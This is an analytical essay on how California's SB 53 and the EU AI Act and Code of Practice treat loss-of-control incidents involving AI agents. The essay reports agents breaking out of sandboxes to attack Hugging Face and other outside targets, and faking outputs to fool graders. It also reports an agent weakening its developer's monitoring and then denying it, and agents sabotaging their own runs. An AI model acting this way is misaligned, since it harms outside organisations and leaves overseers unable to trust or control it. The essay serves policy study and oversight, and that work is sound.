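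According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, OpenAI and Anthropic have put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that let agents get online and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. On this view, the main problem was containment. OpenAI has some evidence for this, because its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products.

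Better containment would have stopped the agents from getting out, but its absence doesn't explain why so many of them tried. The peculiarities of ExploitGym can't explain every case either, because neither the Medicare agent nor the one that downloaded the hospital data was taking a hacking test.

A second explanation is that the agents were too intent on finishing their tasks. When OpenAI first disclosed the breach, it described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. This explanation fits most of the cases well. In both the Medicare portal break-in and the spending of someone else's cryptocurrency, the agents were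 doing what their developer had asked, but by means it would never have approved.

Persistence is a poorer explanation for what happened on the message board. METR describes agents that deliberately ruined their own chances so that others could learn from the result. One gave up its run with a very large budget left, after other agents urged it to sacrifice itself. An agent that cared only about completing its own task would not do this. OpenAI suggests that the agents overgeneralised from training that rewarded teamwork, which is plausible, but it would mean that the training gave them a motive nobody intended.

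Others think this is simply misalignment. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that models that keep trying to break out are severely misaligned even if they rarely succeed, and cites British tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6% of the time. Forlini reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, suspects OpenAI's automated graders had rewarded successful cheating and so made it more likely. OpenAI's findings about its training support his suspicion.

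The agents were clearly misaligned, and persistence and bad rewards explain how they became so. There is much less evidence that they had a lasting hidden goal of their own. But the July investigation cannot settle whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

The monitoring cases are the hardest to explain by persistence alone. OpenAI said they might be a "benign" form of over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. An agent that weakens its developer's monitoring and then denies doing so is much closer to the misleading behaviour that Ó hÉigeartaigh had seen no sign of in July.

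## What must developers tell California about loss of control?

Most of what the public knows about the escapes of 2026 comes from OpenAI, which chose to publish it, or from outsiders who noticed something wrong. Since 1 January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers to report certain AI incidents to the state. But on 10 August a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives the reports, told lawmakers that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The breach fell short because of how the law defines an incident.

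### Who must comply, and what they must publish

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. These "frontier developers" must report incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

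It isn't always obvious which companies these are. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. Developers don't have to publish how much computation they used to train a model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

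The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a model's escape would not qualify just because it cut the developer's market value by $10 billion.

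A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report can be part of the system card, the document that developers usually publish alongside a new model. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, as long as it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. It also sends the state confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

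The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), calls this a "very light-touch approach", since developers still write their own rules. The state can punish a large developer for breaking those rules, failing to publish or report what the law requires, or making misleading statements to the public, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

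Only the attorney general can sue, and a court can impose at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the statute names only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident appears to face no fine under this law.

### The four kinds of incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report can be very short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but lawmakers and the governor will get an anonymised summary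 each year, starting in 2027.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. **Tampering with or theft of weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. The theft of a complete model doesn't count if it hurts nobody.
2. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. **Loss of control.** A developer or user loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. One injured person is enough, but property damage doesn't count here, however large. The law never defines loss of control.
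4. **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Nobody needs to be hurt. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the deception category can give the state a warning before anyone gets hurt. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that governments would surely want to hear about such dangers before mass harm occurs. They also point out that this category is somewhat circular. A developer must report an incident only if it shows a greater risk of catastrophe, but often nobody can judge this without the kind of information a report is meant to produce.

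### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

No court has interpreted these definitions, so what follows is one possible reading of how they apply to real cases.

The breach fails the first three tests fairly clearly. Even if the agents had taken a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face, the theft would not have counted, because no death or injury followed. Their conduct matches two of the routes to catastrophe almost word for word, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the known damage was limited to some credentials, code and internal data, which is far less than $1 billion. The breach was also a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but it injured nobody.

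Whether the agents were deceptive is much less clear. When Arnold and Llerena examined the breach in July, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's investigation later found some evidence that they had. Agents had faked command outputs, and most of the attacking agents aimed to fool a grader.

There are still reasons to doubt that this was the kind of deception the law covers. The grader did not exist, METR saw very little reasoning about deceiving people, and OpenAI maintains that no faked record reached its own graders or monitors. But the law applies to a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, and it doesn't clearly require the attempt to succeed.

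People also disagree about the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to bring out deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception applies to a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer. The broader reading would also excuse developers from reporting deception in almost any test, and many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

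The remaining requirement is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part to satisfy. They argue that a breach with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties, and that most improvements in AI make its actions potentially more consequential. The counterargument is that the incident may have demonstrated a danger much worse than the damage it did, since hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their test and their developer took more than a week to realise it. I think a lawyer could argue either side.

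The state's answer was therefore reasonable, but another answer was possible. The official gave that answer 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their detailed accounts, including the evidence of faked output. In September, a spokesperson for the same office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't establish whether this incident was reportable.

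A report might not have added much in this case anyway. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 19 July and told the public two days later, well within the 15-day limit and in more detail than the law requires. A duty to report would have mattered more for the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had that breach on record by 12 August, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency. Nobody is known to have been hurt in that case either, so on this reading it would have qualified only as deception, if at all.

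### The agent that denied weakening its monitoring

OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that an agent had weakened the company's monitoring and then denied it. That incident fits the law better. OpenAI reported no injury, so the incident could qualify only as deception. The agent seems to have been doing ordinary work, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply.

The incident may not qualify under the law, for two reasons. First, the model must have used deception to subvert its developer's controls, but this agent appears to have weakened the monitoring first and lied afterwards. The lie was part of the subversion if it helped to keep the monitoring weak, but it may have subverted nothing if staff had already fixed the problem. Second, the incident must show an increased risk of catastrophe, which depends on how long the monitoring was weak and what the agent could have done in that time.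 OpenAI thinks the behaviour might have been benign.

On balance, this is a better candidate for a mandatory report than the attack on Hugging Face, even though it did no known harm to anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI makes the first judgment about whether to report it, and the public has no right to see any report it filed.

### How the threshold got so high

California nearly enacted a much stronger law in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to keep the ability to shut the models down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. The audits would have begun in January 2026, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. The bill would also have banned developers from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable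 risk of critical harm.

Eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to reject SB 1047, calling the dangers "hypothetical". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened the working group whose recommendations led to SB 53.

For a few months in 2025, SB 53 included audits too. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that added annual audits of whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols, which would have started in 2030. The July version required only disclosure about shutdown, and the final law doesn't list shutdown among the matters a framework must address.

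Legislators weakened the bill further in September, in changes that the committee attributes to "opposition concerns". They dropped the audits altogether, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust who the law covers. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames lobbying by the tech industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while several trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

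The most important of these late changes for loss of control was the requirement of harm. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary written after Newsom signed the law, lists death or bodily injury among the conditions the last amendments added to both the loss-of-control and model-weight categories. Without that condition, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been reportable as a loss of control, whether or not it involved deception.

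Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented it. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. A shutdown requirement would have made little difference, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents in June but staff let the test continue. An auditor might have spotted the weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, but the first annual audit might not have been finished by July.

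Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 53, argues that California could at least have started working out how to do mandatory audits, which seems right. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, don't regret doing so, and Khanna thinks the federal government should regulate AI instead. But Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop new AI safety plans that revive parts of it (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

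### The assessments OpenAI promised

A developer's duty to follow its published framework is probably easier to apply than the incident definitions. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this duty at least three times that year.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, to comply with SB 53. The framework covers four risks and sets out three tiers for each except harmful manipulation. For loss of control, a Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but not at an expert's level, and it deceives people only in narrow situations with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model works roughly as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought. At Tier 3, a model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it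 is evading human control.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has assigned no tiers to the models it has released since: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did assess them under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that that framework has no category for loss of control.

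OpenAI told Fortune that it is "confident" it complies with SB 53. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices match particular legal requirements.

OpenAI could partly defend itself by pointing to the wording of its newer framework. There it promises to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also commits to publishing details of its assessments, which may not require publishing a tier.

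Even so, the complaint looks strong to me, because OpenAI states in its framework that it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from loss of control. If it made an estimate for Astra that covered catastrophic risk, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary. If it made no estimate for Astra, it seems to have broken its own framework. OpenAI's best reply may be that its tests for AI self-improvement count as a loss-of-control assessment, since the framework lists self-improvement as one source of the risk. But those tests would not measure how well Astra can evade monitoring.

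This was the Midas Project's second complaint of the year. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's own rules required for a model with a High cyber rating. Three proven violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

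### What employees can report

Someone at OpenAI knows whether the company assessed Astra for loss of control, and SB 53 gives that person some whistleblower protection.

LawAI explains that any employee of a frontier developer can report a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities, because California already protects employees who report lawbreaking. Violations include skipping a required assessment, failing to follow the company's own framework, or failing to report an incident. A smaller group, the "covered employees" responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even when the company has broken no law.

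Suppose an OpenAI engineer had wanted to warn the state in June about the agents' message board. If the board was not a critical safety incident, the company had no duty to report it, and its silence was not a violation. To be protected as a whistleblower, the engineer would then have needed to be a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That would have been hard to claim about notes on a software server. The engineer would have been safer reporting that OpenAI had broken its framework, if they could show that it had.

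The law is also unclear about who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the term could mean anyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law leaves out contractors, even though AI companies often use them to test their models, and it doesn't protect outside evaluators. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The law's list of people to whom a covered employee can report includes the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not journalists, whom OpenAI staff told about the hijacked German wiki.

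Employees who qualify get fairly good protection in court. Once they show that their report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Employees can seek damages, legal fees and an order to stop the retaliation, but the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to each person who makes one, and share the reports with directors every quarter. This may turn out to be one of the more useful parts of SB 53, because in July the leaders in charge of OpenAI's response had not heard about the agents' message board.

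### Proposals to fix the law

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This was a considerable change from a year earlier, when OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom comparing state AI rules to regulations that might have held back California's aerospace industry during the Space Race.

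Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI now wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around internal controls.

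Monitoring would fix a weakness, because the 15 days start only when a developer discovers an incident, and a company that doesn't look for incidents may never discover one. But the passages of OpenAI's post that the press quoted call for more monitoring, not for a longer list of incidents to report. The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not the agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring, because no other organisation was involved in that case.

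The proposal would also cost OpenAI less than some of its rivals, since OpenAI had already adopted much of this monitoring. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the expense could become a "moat" protecting established companies. OpenAI itself warned in 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young ones often cannot. Kimura adds that the protections may be necessary anyway, and I agree. SB 53 could deal with much of the problem by limiting the new duty to large developers.

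In September, OpenAI backed California bills that would create a framework for independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

Arnold and Llerena would instead have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or expose a security failure, whether or not anyone gets hurt. To reduce the burden, a developer could send a simple notice during an emergency and the details later. They would also give state agencies the power to investigate and update the rules. Their proposal seems better to me because it would cover the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to decide what an agent intended.

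*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53. It argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims.

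This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but the law is weakest at checking what companies disclose. SB 53 requires no audits, and LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The evidence has also been thin so far, since the state considered the most important AI incident of the year too minor to report. The Carnegie report accepts some of this and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

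New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. All three laws therefore count loss of control only when someone is injured, and leave the same doubt about whether the Hugging Face breach was deception. Arnold and Llerena also complain that some of the state laws restrict what officials can pass on about internal use, so a warning sent to an agency in Illinois might never reach the federal government.

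## What do the EU's rules require on loss of control?

The European Union regulates many of the same companies as California, with much larger penalties. Its AI Act places a few broad duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains in detail how to fulfil them.

### The binding duties

The duties are in Article 55 of the Act, and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* takes up less than a page. They apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU. The company must:

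- test the model by up-to-date methods, including by attacking it, and document the tests
- assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU from the model's development, release or use
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

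A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm across the EU, for instance to public health, security or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. This applies wherever the company has its headquarters, according to the amended text of the Act published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

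The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The article doesn't mention loss of control by name, and it contains very little about what companies should test for or how much risk is too much. Most of that guidance is in the Code.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Those who led the work on the safety chapter spent nine months on it and revised it several times after comments from developers, civil society and other experts. Companies could therefore argue about the wording but did not make the final decision. The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed, together with the AI Board, that following it is an adequate way to comply with the Act.

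*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which deals with loss of control. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list.

According to Euronews (2025), Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some merit. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, for example, while the Code generally requires companies to use them. But the Act requires testing that reflects the state of the art, a standard that needed to be defined.

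A company that refuses to sign the code, as Meta did, must still show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same four duties. Signing mainly makes compliance easier to prove. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

### How the Code deals with loss of control

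The full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It requires every signatory with a model of this kind to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't skip assessing loss of control because it considers the risk too speculative.

The company then goes through a cycle at least once before it puts the model on the market.

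**Scenarios.** The developer writes down ways people might lose control of the model. The Code suggests causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems without human help. It doesn't specify how many scenarios are needed or how detailed they must be.

**Evaluation.** The company tests the model for abilities such as evading human oversight, copying itself and automating AI research. It also tests for tendencies such as misalignment, disregard for the law, resistance to having its goals changed, and "colluding" with other AI systems.

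That list has held up well, since a developer that had seriously tested for collusion and lawlessness before July 2026 would have been looking for roughly the right behaviors.

Testers must also try to stop the model from underperforming on purpose, and they should have enough computing power and tools to bring out its full ability. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's chain of thought. Under the Code, 20 working days is long enough for most evaluations. The company uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, though the estimate can be a word such as "moderate".

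**Acceptance.** Next the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For most other risks it may choose what kind of criteria to use, but for the four named risks it must define risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, be based at least partly on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company must leave a safety margin in case it missed something in testing or the model gets around a safeguard. It must also forecast when it will build a model that reaches the next tier.

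The Code does not say which tier is too dangerous. One developer could accept a model that evades its monitoring once in a thousand attempts, while another accepts only once in a million, and both could be following the Code if each can justify its choice. SB 53 gives companies the same freedom, but under the Code an official can read the full justification and disagree with it.

A company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first take suitable steps, such as holding back or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment.

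This rule has no exception for what competitors are doing. Anthropic dropped a very similar promise from its own policy in February 2026, but the Commission still lists it as a signatory. Anthropic might try to reconcile its policy with the Code by arguing that a risk is acceptable if rivals would create it anyway. The Code doesn't rule that argument out, and how the AI Office responds to it may matter more than most of the testing rules.

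**Mitigation.** The Code suggests safety measures, such as filtering the training data, monitoring the model's outputs, or releasing it to a few vetted users first, but doesn't require these specific ones. The security rules are stricter, because a company that skips a listed measure must replace it with something equally effective. They also treat an AI model as a possible insider threat, alongside spies and disgruntled employees. Companies must reduce the risk that a model copies itself outside their systems, for instance by running it in a sandbox, and must check training data for tampering.

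The company must give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time the model goes on sale, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make them unacceptable. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't have to rely on examples the company picked. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

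A company acting in good faith can get up to 15 more working days to submit the full report if it hands in an interim one. Companies must normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risk.

### What was new in it

Much of this cycle came from the companies' own frameworks, and the Code's acceptance tiers are equivalent to the capability thresholds in those frameworks. The Code's most important additions concern who besides the companies can examine their work.

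Developers had worked with outside testers before, but had largely set the terms themselves. Under the Code, qualified evaluators with no financial or managerial dependence on the company must test the model before release. After release, the company must give other independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 working days.

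The requirement to test before release has two exceptions. A company can skip the testing if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for instance by advertising for 20 working days, and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception could matter a good deal because few qualified evaluators are available.

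The Code also sets requirements for how a company organises itself. It suggests that at least one senior executive monitor risk management without also being responsible for research or products. This would partly separate the people who judge a model from the people who want to launch it.

The Code may have had the largest effect on companies that had made the least progress on their frameworks. Neither xAI nor Mistral had published a finished framework by the spring of 2025, despite promising one at Seoul. By signing the Code, each committed to writing one for any model with systemic risk and to giving the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days of adopting it. Signing doesn't prove that a company's framework will be good, but these commitments are better evidence of outside influence than the Code's effect on the three leading developers.

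### What counts as a serious incident

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident or malfunction of an AI system qualifies if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
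- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU definition covers more than California's definition of loss of control, which requires death or bodily injury. But the EU definition still requires some kind of harm, so it excludes cases where a model escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone or damaging anything.

It's also unclear how much harm an incident must cause before it has to be reported. The Commission's draft guidance counts life-threatening illness, hospitalisation and even temporary impairment of a bodily function as serious harm to health (Taylor Wessing, 2025). But Freshfields points out that the draft applies only to "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act, and doesn't address the duty to report incidents involving the most advanced general-purpose models.

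The Code gives signatories firmer instructions, with deadlines that depend on what happened:

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying-out of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

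The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in an incident. The company must report even if it only suspects that involvement is reasonably likely. It gets twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading.

The first report covers the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards the model got around.

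Signatories must also look for incidents, for example by checking media and police reports and by telling users and others how to report problems. This makes it harder for signatories to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

### If a model copies out its own weights

A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer could keep running after its developer switched off the original. This is one of the clearest ways people could permanently lose control. California's injury requirement could delay a report until long after the copy had spread.

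The Code puts self-copying in the five-day category and does not mention injury. Its definition covers "access or transfer" of the weights or associated assets from secure storage, so a model that got into the storage but failed to finish the copy would seem to count.

However, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's if the two conflict. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four outcomes, and neither a cybersecurity breach nor the copying of weights is among them. A company could argue that a copy that merely sits on a rented server has caused no serious harm, so there is no serious incident and no reporting deadline.

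The argument that a breach must also cause one of the Act's four harms is possible but weak. If that were so, the Code would have little reason to mention self-copying. The Code also calls for signatories to read its rules in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer would have trouble explaining how keeping quiet about an escaped copy of its model served that purpose. It would still be better for the Commission to settle the point before a case arises.

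### Hugging Face and RubyGems

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It traced the attack to its own agents on 19 July, so the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have been 24 July.

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required the report.

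The case for reporting is strong under the Code, because OpenAI had signed it and its agents had plainly carried out a cyberattack. It is less certain under the Act alone. If the stolen credentials or internal data included personal data, the attack may have breached EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Taking private code and altering a repository might also count as serious harm to property, but nobody has defined how much harm is "serious".

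If Hugging Face had noticed the agents an hour after they got in and locked them out before they copied or changed anything, it would be hard to point to a death, a damaged network, a violated right or any lost property. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it owed no report. But the agents would still have escaped from the same sandbox and ignored the limits of their task without OpenAI noticing. Whether the AI Office learns of a loss of control may therefore depend on how quickly the victim reacts, which doesn't measure how safe the developer's methods are.

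Something like this may have happened with RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download software packages. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, but it could not confirm the rest.

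A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also hadn't reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting its duty to report fairly narrowly.

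That reading is defensible, since there is no public evidence of serious harm in either case. But if the researchers are right about RubyGems, the AI Office had good reason to want to know. RubyGems would have been the second known outside target of OpenAI's agents in the same few months, and a warning in May or June might have drawn attention to the weak sandboxes before July.

The Code partly addresses events like these through its rules on "near misses", situations in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't need its own incident report, but if it seriously undermines the company's case that a model is safe, the company must update its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office. Near misses involving a similar model can count too, so an escape by one of OpenAI's research models could require an updated report on a model OpenAI sells.

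The company decides whether its case has weakened that much, and the Code allows it "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. A regulator might therefore not learn of a near miss until weeks later, if at all.

The agent that weakened OpenAI's monitoring and then denied doing so would probably fall into this gap. OpenAI reported no harm to people or property, so the episode was at most a near miss under the EU's rules. The EU covers many more kinds of damage than California does, but California's deception category can apply before any damage occurs, so neither law is stricter in every respect.

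### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Article 55 carried no penalties for their first year. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to answer a request for information.

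The AI Office began with requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models. The experts behind the safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower channel a year earlier.

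The Commission's tone hardened as more agent incidents came to light. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, urged companies to release their newest models only once the models have passed safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

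Virkkunen also said that the AI Office was asking about security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of, about external evaluation, and about the monitoring of how people use the models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests about the attack on Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's model had entered.

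Once a company receives a formal request, it risks a fine if it decides for itself how much to say. This is a modest step, but SB 53 gives California's incident office no clear power to make such requests.

The Commission later asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). That question matters beyond the individual attacks because the Code depends on companies being able to monitor their models. If they couldn't, its rules on tests and safeguards would offer less protection.

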